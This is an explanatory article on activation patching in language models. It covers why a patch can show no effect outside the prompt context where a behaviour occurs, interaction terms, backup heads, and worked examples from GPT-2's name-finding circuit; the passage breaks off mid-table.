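# Why an intervention on a language model can do nothing outside the prompt context where the behaviour occurs

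## What a patch is and what "no effect" means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal components and the computations they carry out. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, which are deliberate changes to the numbers inside a model while it runs. To test whether a component of a language model produces a behaviour, a researcher changes that component's numbers and watches the output. If the output changes, the component had something to do with the behaviour, but it may still be involved even if the output stays the same.

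That conclusion is risky because an intervention that greatly changes the output under one prompt can do nothing under another, even when the researcher changes the same component in the same way.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. This example comes from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts run intervention experiments. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. An activation is the vector that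 a component produces, or that the model holds at a given layer and position.

Heads and MLPs add their output to the vector already there instead of replacing it. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describes attention at a layer as the sum of what its heads write. The running total at each position is the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Anything a head writes at layer 5 is therefore available to all the layers above, whether or not they use it.

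After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities, which are used to choose the next token.

### Three runs in Paris and Rome

Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use this pair to lay out the standard experiment, which has three runs:

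1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output. ("Corrupted" is only a label. There is nothing wrong with the prompt.)
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one chosen component with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. Everything after that point computes as usual.

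That overwriting is the patch. To measure what it did, Zhang and Nanda take the logit difference (LD), which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and scale it:

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) ÷ (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that moves it from −4 to −2 scores 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. The patch has closed a quarter of the gap between the two runs, but the model still completes the prompt with "Rome" because the logit difference is still negative.

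A researcher who checked only which word came out on top would have called that patch a failure. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the practical guide from which much of the usual advice comes, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy miss contributions that don't cross a threshold. Probabilities can also mislead, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, because components add to the residual stream and the logits are close to a linear readout of it. A head that always adds one unit in favour of "Paris" scores one unit whatever the baseline. But a patch that merely damages the model can also increase the logit difference in favour of "Paris" by lowering the logit of "Rome", so they advise checking the two logits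 separately and computing several measures.

"No effect" therefore always means no effect on a particular quantity. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) uses the same 0% to 100% scale, but to measure the similarity between two internal representations near the end of the model. A patch could score well on that measure but barely change the logits.

Lincroft and colleagues give an example of a patch that works. They extend both prompts with "the city of", then replace the layer-20 activation at "um", the last token of "Colosseum", with the layer-20 activation at "Tower". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome". They caution that one such success does not show that the model stores the information only at that site, or that the same site matters for another pair of prompts.

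The second prompt also determines which components a patch can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a prompt about the Colosseum. Swapping activations with "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while swapping with "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds those that track the language. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" finds those that select which fact to recall. A component that represents "this is a statement about a location" has nearly the same value for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so swapping the two values changes little or nothing, however much the model relies on that component.

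### Denoising and noising

The experiment above copies an activation from the Eiffel Tower run, where the model answers "Paris", into the Colosseum run, where it doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, noising, copies an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run and tests whether the original activation was necessary for "Paris".

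The two directions often give different answers, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a circuit of two components, A and B, that feed the output.

| How the output depends on A and B | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| Either A or B is enough | Behaviour returns | No effect |

When the output needs both A and B, restoring only A has no effect because B still has its corrupted value. When either is enough, corrupting only A has no effect because B is intact and can produce the output without it. Each direction of patching can therefore miss a component that is part of the mechanism, as A is in both "no effect" cells.

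Their toy example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer, which combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the representations of both words. Denoising them one at a time finds only the neuron. Denoising the head alone has no effect because it restores only "Nobel", and the neuron also requires "Peace", which is missing from the corrupted prompt.

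Measurements also show this kind of disagreement. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested internal features that track how two words relate. For hypernymy, the relation of a word to a broader term (such as "dog" to "animal"), the features were enough to push the model towards that relation, yet removing them did little harm. The paper attributes this to the model encoding hypernymy redundantly across many features. A separate test fits that explanation. Reversing the word order lowered accuracy by only 0.07 to 0.09 for hypernymy, compared with 0.24 to 0.29 for the opposite relation, where a compact set of features was both sufficient and necessary. Redundancy is still an inference from these results, but someone who ran only the removal test would have badly underrated the hypernymy features.

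The practical remedy is to run both directions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores the same set of heads on removal and on recovery, and patches the whole set at once so that the score includes dependencies between heads. If only one direction is available, a zero from denoising is weaker evidence than a zero from noising, other things equal, because Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as usually the less sensitive of the two. They suggest using prompts that differ in one narrow respect, which makes denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive.

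### Ablation and steering

Patching is one of three common interventions. Another, ablation, removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to a value from an unrelated prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching in most situations because an activation usually carries several pieces of information at once. Ablating one in the Colosseum prompt may remove the landmark, the language and the fact that the sentence concerns a place, and the researcher can't tell which loss changed the output. Zero can also be a value that later layers don't normally receive. The documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score text, includes a warning about this problem. It also keeps the 2024 labels, "noising" for tests of necessity and "denoising" for tests of sufficiency.

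The result of an ablation can depend on the method. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists three choices that researchers often leave unstated: the replacement value, the measure, and the reference set of inputs.

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations to push its behaviour one way. In the usual method, described in *Negative Before Positive* (2026), researchers record activations under two contrasting conditions, subtract one from the other, and add the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model runs. A patch inserts a value that the component had on another prompt, whereas a steered activation may be unlike any the model would produce by itself. The researcher also chooses the strength of the push, so a steering experiment can show no effect because the push was too small.

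### Modes

On most keyboards, the 8 on the number pad types a digit when Num Lock is on and moves the cursor up when it is off. Someone who tested the key with Num Lock off and looked only for digits on the screen would find none, even though that key is the one that types an 8.

A mode is the state a prompt puts a language model in, where a given behaviour does or does not occur. The prompt may include worked examples, and it may be formatted as a chat or as plain text. Some models can also either reason at length before answering or answer directly. The model's weights are the same in every mode, but its activations differ, and so does the way later layers process a given activation.

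Heimersheim and Nanda caution in their guide that patching results apply to the kinds of prompt in the experiment and don't show how the model behaves elsewhere. Researchers tend to remember this about positive findings, but it applies equally to a patch that had no effect.

### Null results and controls

A null is a result in which the intervention produced no detectable change in the measured output. It therefore depends on what the measurement can detect, an issue medical laboratories have long had procedures for. For example, the COVID-19 test from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention copies genetic material repeatedly and checks whether a fluorescent signal crosses a threshold within 40 cycles (CDC, 2023). The test targets two stretches of viral RNA and, separately, a human gene that any proper swab should contain.

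When a patient's sample gives no viral signal, that result is a null, and the laboratory checks its controls before believing it. A negative control is a test that should show nothing, such as a well that holds pure water in place of RNA. If that well gives a signal, something has probably contaminated the run, and the laboratory throws the results out. A positive control is a test that should show an effect, such as a well of synthetic RNA known to trigger every part of the test. The reagents have failed if it gives no signal. The human gene is a similar control within each patient's sample. When the viral signal is absent, the laboratory reports "not detected" if the human signal is clear and "invalid" if that is absent too, because the swab may have missed or the extraction may have failed.

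According to the CDC instructions, even a "not detected" result does not rule out an infection. A working control shows that the test can detect something, but not that it would detect a small amount.

Interpretability researchers have their own version of the water well. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, includes a run that patches nothing and confirms that the output probability comes out exactly the same. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), on models that process speech, repeats its patch at the first layer, where the effect is close to zero. The change in output that follows a patch at a late layer is thus not something that any swap of activations would cause. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* compares an ablation with other disturbances of the same size at the same place. (The "nulls" of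 its title are negative controls, not null results.)

Checks of this kind guard against false effects but help little when a patch has no effect. Lincroft and colleagues give the textbook interpretation of a null result, that the relevant information must be elsewhere in the model. The head in the "Nobel Peace" circuit is a counterexample, since it held the right information but lacked a partner. Later in the paper, Lincroft and colleagues concede that, to a learner, a patch with no effect looks the same as a badly built prompt or a broken tool. Professionals do not necessarily do better. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), an intervention chosen because it should work had a detectable effect in 7% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and layer.

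If a researcher patches a component under some prompt and the output doesn't change, the component may be irrelevant to the behaviour. It may also be part of a working pathway, a chain of components that carries the information in another mode, which this prompt has switched off. Or the test may have been unable to detect an effect even if there was one.

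## Why the rest of the computation decides whether a patch matters

A patch directly changes only one activation. The output changes only if later components respond to the patch, and their response depends on activations that the researcher did not touch. The patch can fail to affect the output in at least five ways. Some are properties of the model and others are errors in the experiment, but the measured effect is zero in every case.

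### A missing input

The attention head in the "Nobel Peace" circuit had no effect under denoising because the neuron it feeds also needed "Peace". Such a circuit is an AND gate, whereas in an OR gate, either input is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third kind, the ADDER gate, where every input contributes its own share. Noising and denoising can both detect it, so *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) classifies a connection as an ADDER if both methods find it.

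Suppose one input of an AND gate comes from the prompt context where the behaviour occurs, for example from worked examples in the prompt. Denoising the other input will do nothing under any prompt without those examples, like denoising the "Nobel Peace" head. This null result shows that the component is not sufficient by itself under that prompt, but not whether it matters when the first input is present. Patching both inputs together can settle that question if the researcher knows what the first input is.

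### An inactive reader

A patched activation can also reach a later component intact without changing that component's output. Many artificial neurons apply a threshold. The simplest kind, a ReLU, outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network in which one such unit computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 before the threshold. Suppose h3 is 1 and the others are 0, so the total is −1 and the unit outputs 0. A patch that raises h1 by 0.8 brings the total to −0.2, and the output is still 0. If h3 had been 0, the same patch would have produced an output of 0.8, so h3 acts as a gate on h1.

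Language models mostly use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so a closed gate tends to let through a small effect that is hard to tell from noise.

Patching an active component does not always affect the output. Grant and colleagues describe a direction that affects later layers only through its sign. Patching its value from 3 to 1 changes nothing, but patching it from 3 to −1 can change the answer. A researcher who chose two prompts whose values had the same sign would find no effect, even though the model relies on that direction.

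A patch can have no effect because the component that reads the patched activation is inactive. This means the prompt context has switched the pathway off, which is often what the researcher wanted to find out. A null result alone doesn't establish this, so the researcher has to show that the same patch works when the component is active. It also helps to record the component's activation in both contexts, because the final output can't show where the change was lost.

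### Attention to unpatched tokens

An attention head computes a query at the current token and compares it with a key at each position so far. The better the key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. A patch on the last token can change the query, but the keys and the copied content at earlier positions still come from the original prompt.

Suppose a sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The small language model GPT-2 completes it with "Mary". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) summarises an explanation from earlier work. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal at the last token that amounts to "don't attend to the second name". Later heads, called Name Movers, use this signal to select a name from earlier in the sentence and copy it to the last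 token.

Suppose a researcher saves the last-token activation after layer 8 and patches it into "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a bottle of milk to". The normal answer is "Bob". If the explanation is right, the patched signal directs the Name Movers away from the second name, and the answer becomes "Alice". It can't become "Mary", because the model had not yet copied "Mary" to the last token when the researcher saved the activation, and the new prompt doesn't contain the name. Someone who measured only the logit of "Mary" would see no effect and might conclude that the activation carries no information about the answer. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found the position signal at the last token mainly from layer 8 and the name itself only from layer 9, which fits this order of events.

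The problem is worse when the earlier text creates the mode. If a researcher takes the last token's activation from a prompt with twenty worked examples and patches it into a prompt with none, the patch transfers only what the model has gathered at that token by that layer. Heads in later layers still attend to a prompt without examples. A null result then reflects the position of the patch and is weak evidence about the pathway. The researcher can patch the earlier positions too, or patch the last token at a later layer. Both remedies transfer more of the model's state, so a positive result is less informative about any one component.

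### A saturated output

A patch can change the output logits and still barely change the probability being measured. Makelov and colleagues report that GPT-2's logit difference on the name task averages about 3.5, so it favours the right name by about 33 to 1. If the two names were the only options, a component that added 1 to this difference would raise the probability of the right name only from 97.1% to 98.9%.

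This null result comes from the measure, and using the logit difference avoids it. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Saturation inside the model is harder to fix. A head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token can hardly attend to it more, whatever the researcher adds to the query. The effect can then show up only on a prompt where the head's attention is less concentrated on that token.

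### A backup component

Removing a component may do little because another one compensates. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers while a model recalled facts and found that another layer often partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which might teach a network to compensate by randomly disabling parts of it during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the tests from narrow tasks to the general text that models train on, and from whole layers to individual heads. Many later layers compensated, but the amount varied between heads, and the paper describes the process as imperfect and noisy.

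*Copy Suppression* (2023) distinguishes two ways the model compensates in the name task when the Name Movers fail. Backup heads attend more to the correct name and raise its logit. Other heads, which normally lower that name's logit, attend to the name less once the Name Movers stop promoting it, and so lower its logit less. This second mechanism lets the output recover without any head taking over the Name Movers' job.

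In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured overlapping functions on another task. GPT-2 reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour endings above 32. The score is the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the others. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate losses. Each MLP matters more when the other is missing, so ablating only one at a time underestimates the importance of both.

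When a patch has no effect because a backup component compensates, the patched component is unnecessary for the behaviour under that prompt. It may still have been active, though, and patching it may have an effect in a mode where the backup is inactive. A single backup seldom compensates fully. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from McGrath and colleagues, which leaves about 30% of the original effect to detect.

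### The interaction term

All five causes make a component's effect depend on the rest of the computation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues express that dependence with a formula that requires four runs of the model. It comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a treatment's effect according to the routes it takes. In the formula, a is the clean prompt, a′ is the corrupted prompt and M is the component. M(a) and M(a′) are the component's activations on the two prompts, and Y is the measured output, such as a logit difference.

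- Y(a) is the output of the normal run on the clean prompt.
- Y(a′) is the output of the normal run on the corrupted prompt.
- Y(a′, M(a)) is the output of the denoising run, where the model processes the corrupted prompt but M has its clean activation.
- Y(a, M(a′)) is the output of the noising run, where the model processes the clean prompt but M has its corrupted activation.

The denoising effect is the pure indirect effect, or PIE:

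PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The noising effect is the natural indirect effect, or NIE:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

The interaction, INT, is the difference between them:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

So the noising effect equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. (Names vary. Judea Pearl, who introduced the term "natural indirect effect", used it for the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE.)

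Both effects measure what M contributes, but everything that bypasses M comes from the corrupted prompt for the PIE and from the clean prompt for the NIE. The interaction is positive when the clean background makes M's contribution larger and negative when it makes it smaller. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this with a medical study in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause *H. pylori* infection in younger people but to prevent it in older ones, so the effect of alcohol can't be usefully stated without specifying an age.

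The residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers receive only the sum of this information and the component's output. When those layers process the sum nonlinearly, the effect of a component M depends on what else is in the stream, so no single number can describe that effect in every context.

The three gates show what the sign of the interaction can mean. Suppose M is one input to each gate and the bypass carries the other. Both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

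| Structure | Denoising effect (PIE) | Noising effect (NIE) | Interaction (INT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Missing inputs and closed gates therefore tend to give positive interactions, while backups tend to give negative ones. Inferring the mechanism from the sign of the interaction is less safe. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive interactions both for GPT-2 heads that feed the name-finding pathway and for heads that push the answer towards the wrong name, but only the first group fits the AND pattern.

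### A worked case with a gate

Suppose a model's output is

Y = 4gc + 0.5c

Here g is a gate that equals 1 in the mode and 0 outside it, and c equals 1 when the component is active and 0 when it is not. The proposed pathway, 4gc, works only in the mode, while 0.5c is a weak direct route to the output that works in or out of the mode. Suppose the clean prompt puts the model in the mode and activates the component, and the corrupted prompt does neither.

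| Run | g | c | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Y(a) | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Noising, Y(a, M(a′)) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising, Y(a′, M(a)) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted, Y(a′) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing c in the mode produces a drop of 4.5, while inserting it outside the mode produces a gain of 0.5. The interaction is 4.5 − 0.5 − 0 + 0 = 4.

On the usual scale, where 1 means full restoration of the clean result, the denoising patch scores 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or 0.11. If the output varies by a unit or two from prompt to prompt, a researcher running a small experiment will probably report no effect. They will have missed eight-ninths of what the component does in the mode, even though the patch worked perfectly.

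Suppose the researcher runs both prompts outside the mode, so that g is 0 throughout and only c changes. Noising and denoising both give 0.5, and the interaction is 0. The interaction is also 0 if both prompts are in the mode, where noising and denoising both give 4.5. An interaction of 0 can therefore mean either that there is no gate or that the gate was in the same position in all four runs. To find a gate, the experiment has to include prompts that put the gate in different positions.

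### Why distant prompts interact more

The size of the interaction depends on how far apart the two prompts' activations are. We can picture the output as the height of a surface above a parallelogram. Moving along one side changes M from its corrupted activation to its clean one, and moving along the other side does the same for the bypass. The four corners are the four runs. The NIE is the rise along one edge, the PIE is the rise along the opposite edge, and the interaction is the difference between the two rises.

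If the surface is flat, opposite edges rise by the same amount even when it is tilted, so the interaction is zero. An affine computation, which only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant, produces a flat surface. Changing the background may then shift the output, but it doesn't alter what M adds to it. The interaction can differ from zero only if the slope in M's direction changes with the background. If that slope changes at a steady rate, the interaction grows with both the size of the background change and the size of the change in M.

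The proof by Vaidyanathan and colleagues follows the same route. It writes each rise as the sum (an integral) of the slopes along its edge and subtracts one from the other. The difference between the slopes on the two edges is in turn the sum of all the small changes in slope on the way across. What remains is the second derivative of the output, averaged over the parallelogram:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

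Here δ_M is the change in the component's activation between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the averaged matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the surface bends. The superscript T makes the first vector a row, so the product is a single number. The size of the interaction is therefore at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature on the parallelogram.

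In the worked case, the curvature between g and c is 4 everywhere. If we move the corrupted prompt closer to the clean one, so that g and c are both 0.5 there instead of 0, the noising effect becomes 2.25 and the denoising effect 1.25. Halving both distances therefore reduces the interaction from 4 to 1.

The bound only limits how large the interaction can be, and distant prompts can have none at all. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from short programs, and in 99 of them found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component and prompt pair. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects mostly add up. Researchers use these compiled models to check methods for finding circuits, because the right answer is known. A method could pass that check without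 being tested on the kind of gate that produces a misleading null result in a trained model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest reporting the interaction as a sign of how far a conclusion depends on the prompt. They don't recommend trying to remove it, because controlling for it completely would require testing every combination of components, which is infeasible in a large model. For a single component, anyone who has run both noising and denoising already has the four numbers needed to calculate the interaction. The calculation requires activations from two real prompts. PIE and INT are undefined for an ablation that inserts an average over many prompts, because no prompt produces that average.

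### Effects through unused pathways

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and credit the proposed pathway with an effect produced another way. In the worked case, steering c up to 9 outside the mode would give an output of 4.5, the same as in the mode, without using the proposed pathway. Makelov and colleagues showed that even a patch with values from real prompts can produce the expected effect by a route the model does not normally use.

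Patching along one direction replaces only the part of an activation that lies along that direction. For this to change the output, the activation's value along the direction must differ between the two prompts, and the direction must be able to affect later layers. A direction can have both properties by being the sum of two unrelated directions. The first, called disconnected, differs between the prompts but does not affect later layers. The second, called dormant, could affect later layers but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along the sum uses the difference in the disconnected part to change the dormant part.

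Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Normally, only the third unit affects the output. If we patch activations from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the sum of the first two units' directions, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the other run's output through the second unit, which is 0 on every natural input.

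They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2's layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the name task. They measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Patching the whole MLP scored −8%, so the preference grew slightly. Patching one direction within it, which they found by optimising for an effect, scored 46.7%. Removing the disconnected part of that direction lowered the score to 13.5%, although that part scored 0% by itself. A direction in the residual stream that they considered genuine scored 140.7%, and 127.5% after a similar removal.

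There is a lot of room for such directions. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output only 768, so at least three-quarters of the hidden space has no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" for these results. They applied the same removal test to the third unit of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier of the signal. With inputs of 1 and 5, patching that unit gives an output of 5. Removing the part of its direction that the output weights cancel reduces the output to 1.8, a fifth of the effect, so the correct unit would fail the test too. They also note that the 46.7% patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they call a failure to find any relevant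 structure. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this second point in their own paper, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer and that three of that strength would change the prediction.

The objection to the removal test is sound, so a drop after removal shouldn't count as proof by itself. Patching the whole MLP gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone divides up a direction. If the MLP normally carried the position of the name, transferring its entire activation should have transferred the position too, unless two parts of the activation cancelled out. Wu and colleagues also found almost no position information in the MLP. The two groups disagree about what to call the one-direction effect, but neither thinks that GPT-2 normally solves the task in that MLP.

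Grant and colleagues show that the effect of an unused pathway can depend on context. In their small network, adding the average difference between two classes, A and B, to an input of class B changes the answer to A, as intended. For one of the two class-B inputs, the whole effect passes through the unit with the threshold described earlier, which outputs 0 on every natural input. They then give the network an extra number that represents context. When this number is below 0.75, the patched network answers A, and the researcher sees nothing wrong. Between 0.75 and 1, the patched network answers C, which it would not do at those values without the patch.

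They call this a dormant behavioural change, meaning that it has no visible effect in one set of contexts but alters behaviour in others. They recommend reporting how far an intervention pushes activations from their natural values and repeating the intervention in several contexts, although no experiment can test every context.

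## Name-finding and verb-agreement circuits in GPT-2

The name task shows these interactions in a real language model. Researchers know unusually well how GPT-2 does this task because *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2023) traced the behaviour to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The 26 heads and the connections between them form a circuit, the part of a model that is mostly responsible for how it performs a task. Wang and colleagues removed heads in groups as well as one at a time, which few later studies have done, and so found heads that matter only when others are missing.

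### The heads that find the name

Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Researchers call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object (the person who receives the drink) and John is the subject. The circuit supposedly finds all the names, discards any that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. The heads fall into seven groups:

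- Three Duplicate Token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and output its position.
- Two Previous Token heads act at the word after the first "John", which is "and", and copy information about "John" there.
- Four Induction heads also act at the second "John". They attend to that "and", which gives the model a second sign that "John" has occurred before.
- Four S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) are the ones in layers 7 and 8 that turn the Name Movers away from "John". They act at the last token and attend to the second "John".
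- Three Name Movers copy the remaining name into the output.
- Two Negative Name Movers push the answer towards the wrong name.
- Eight Backup Name Movers had a noticeable direct effect on the answer once Wang and colleagues had removed the Name Movers. Only four of the eight behave much like Name Movers themselves.

Researchers label heads by layer and number, both counted from 0, so L9H9 is the last-but-two head of the last-but-two layer.

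The nine heads in the first three groups detect the repeated name. They help the model only if the S-Inhibition heads use their output and the Name Movers then use the output of the S-Inhibition heads.

### Removing the detectors and inserting them

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The first prompt in each pair repeats a name, like the one above. The second has the same wording but three different, newly drawn names, for example "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Noising removes a head's contribution from the first prompt, and denoising inserts it into the second. The table gives the average change each causes in the logit difference between the right and the wrong name, along with the head's rank among all 144.

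| Head | Group | Loss when removed (rank) | Gain when inserted (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L5H5 | Induction | 1.08 (2) | 0.02 (19) |
| L3H0 | Duplicate Token | 0.54 (5) | 0.00 (63) |
| L4H11 | Previous Token | 0.45 (7) | 0.00 (62) |
| L6H9 | Induction | 0.44 (8) | 0.00 (52) |
| L5H9 | Induction | 0.38 (9) | 0.01 (32) |
| L0H1 | Duplicate Token | 0.18 (14) | −0.14 (139) |
| L0H10 | Duplicate Token | 0.17 (16) | −0.01 (129) |
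| L5H8 | Induction | 0.11 (22) | 0.00 (59) |
| L2H2 | Previous Token | 0.06 (26) | −0.01 (123) |

All nine heads rank in the top 26 by removal, 26 being the size of the circuit, but only L5H5 ranks that high by insertion. The contrast is greater for L8H6, an S-Inhibition head. Removing it lowers the score by 1.21, more than removing any other head, but inserting it changes the score by −0.02, which ranks it 133rd.

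A small sample does not explain these zeros, since the 95% confidence interval for inserting L5H5 runs from about 0.00 to 0.04. The effects would have been much harder to estimate from only ten prompts, because for 22 of the 26 heads the effect of insertion varies between prompts by more than its average.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the zeros to the comparison prompt, which contains no repeated name for the detection mechanism to operate on. The choice of measure probably contributes too. The four-run formula requires the same output in every run, so the score in the three-name prompt is still the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", although neither name appears there. As in the earlier patch between sentences with different names, a signal that worked perfectly could raise the logit of "Bob" and hardly change the score. The Name Movers don't have this problem because their output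 carries the name itself. The zeros therefore don't show whether the detectors' signal reached the Name Movers. Recording where the Name Movers attend, or the logits of "Alice" and "Bob", would help to determine whether it did.

Removing heads in pairs gives better evidence for the proposed pathway. Removing L5H5 causes a drop of 1.08 when everything else is intact, but only about 0.58 when L8H6 has already been removed, as we should expect if much of L5H5's influence passes through L8H6. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern, usually weaker, in all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a detector. All of these tests used prompts with a repeated name, where the pathway is in use.

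### A comparison prompt that only swaps the names

The second prompt can also be one that merely swaps the two names. Both prompts then contain a repeated name, and the interaction largely disappears. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how removal and insertion rank the 144 heads, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are identical. It is 0.51 with three different names and 0.92 with swapped names. (In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the figure for three different names falls to 0.15.)

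Swapping the names improves agreement, but all four Induction heads then rank outside the top 26 under removal, including L5H5, which had ranked second. This makes sense if a large part of their output is the information that a name has occurred before. That is true of both prompts, so replacing one prompt's activation with the other's removes little of this information.

A researcher who used only swapped names would therefore find that noising and denoising agree, and might conclude that the Induction heads have little to do with the task. That would be wrong, even though the prompts differ in only one narrow respect, as good practice recommends. Agreement between the two directions shows that the background made little difference in that comparison, but not that the comparison changed what the heads respond to.

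### Why removing L9H9 does so little

The Name Movers show the reverse pattern. Inserting L9H9 into the three-name prompt raises the score by 2.575, more than inserting any other head does. Removing it from the normal prompt lowers the score by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop. The interaction is −2.281, so the rest of the model cancels nearly nine-tenths of the effect the head has alone. L9H6, another Name Mover, ranks second on insertion and 142nd on removal, and removing it raises the score by 0.473.

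The four backup heads that behave like Name Movers also have negative interactions. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed all three Name Movers together, three of those four heads mattered about as much as before. Those three were not filling in for the missing heads, so backup behaviour does not explain their negative interactions.

The effects of other heads do change when the Name Movers are removed. Removing L10H2 lowers performance by only 0.05 in the intact model, but by 0.31 once the Name Movers are gone. L11H2's contribution goes from −0.36 in the intact model to +0.24 without the Name Movers, so an experimenter would call it harmful in the first setting and helpful in the second. L10H7, a Negative Name Mover, also becomes helpful when the Name Movers are missing.

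The effect of removing a whole group of heads also depends on which other heads are intact. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowers the average score by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. This is because removing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already gone. In 860 of the 1,000 pairs, removing all 144 heads did less damage than removing only the circuit.

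### Prompts that repeat both names

Changing the prompts can also expose connections that seemed unimportant. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" into the prompt, just before John gives the drink. Both names now occur twice, so an algorithm that discards repeated names has no name left to output. GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" above "John", with a probability of about 89%. A third kind of prompt adds "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurs more often than "John".

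They then tested the circuit by itself, replacing everything outside it with averages. With 200 prompts of each kind, the logit differences were:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "John" repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
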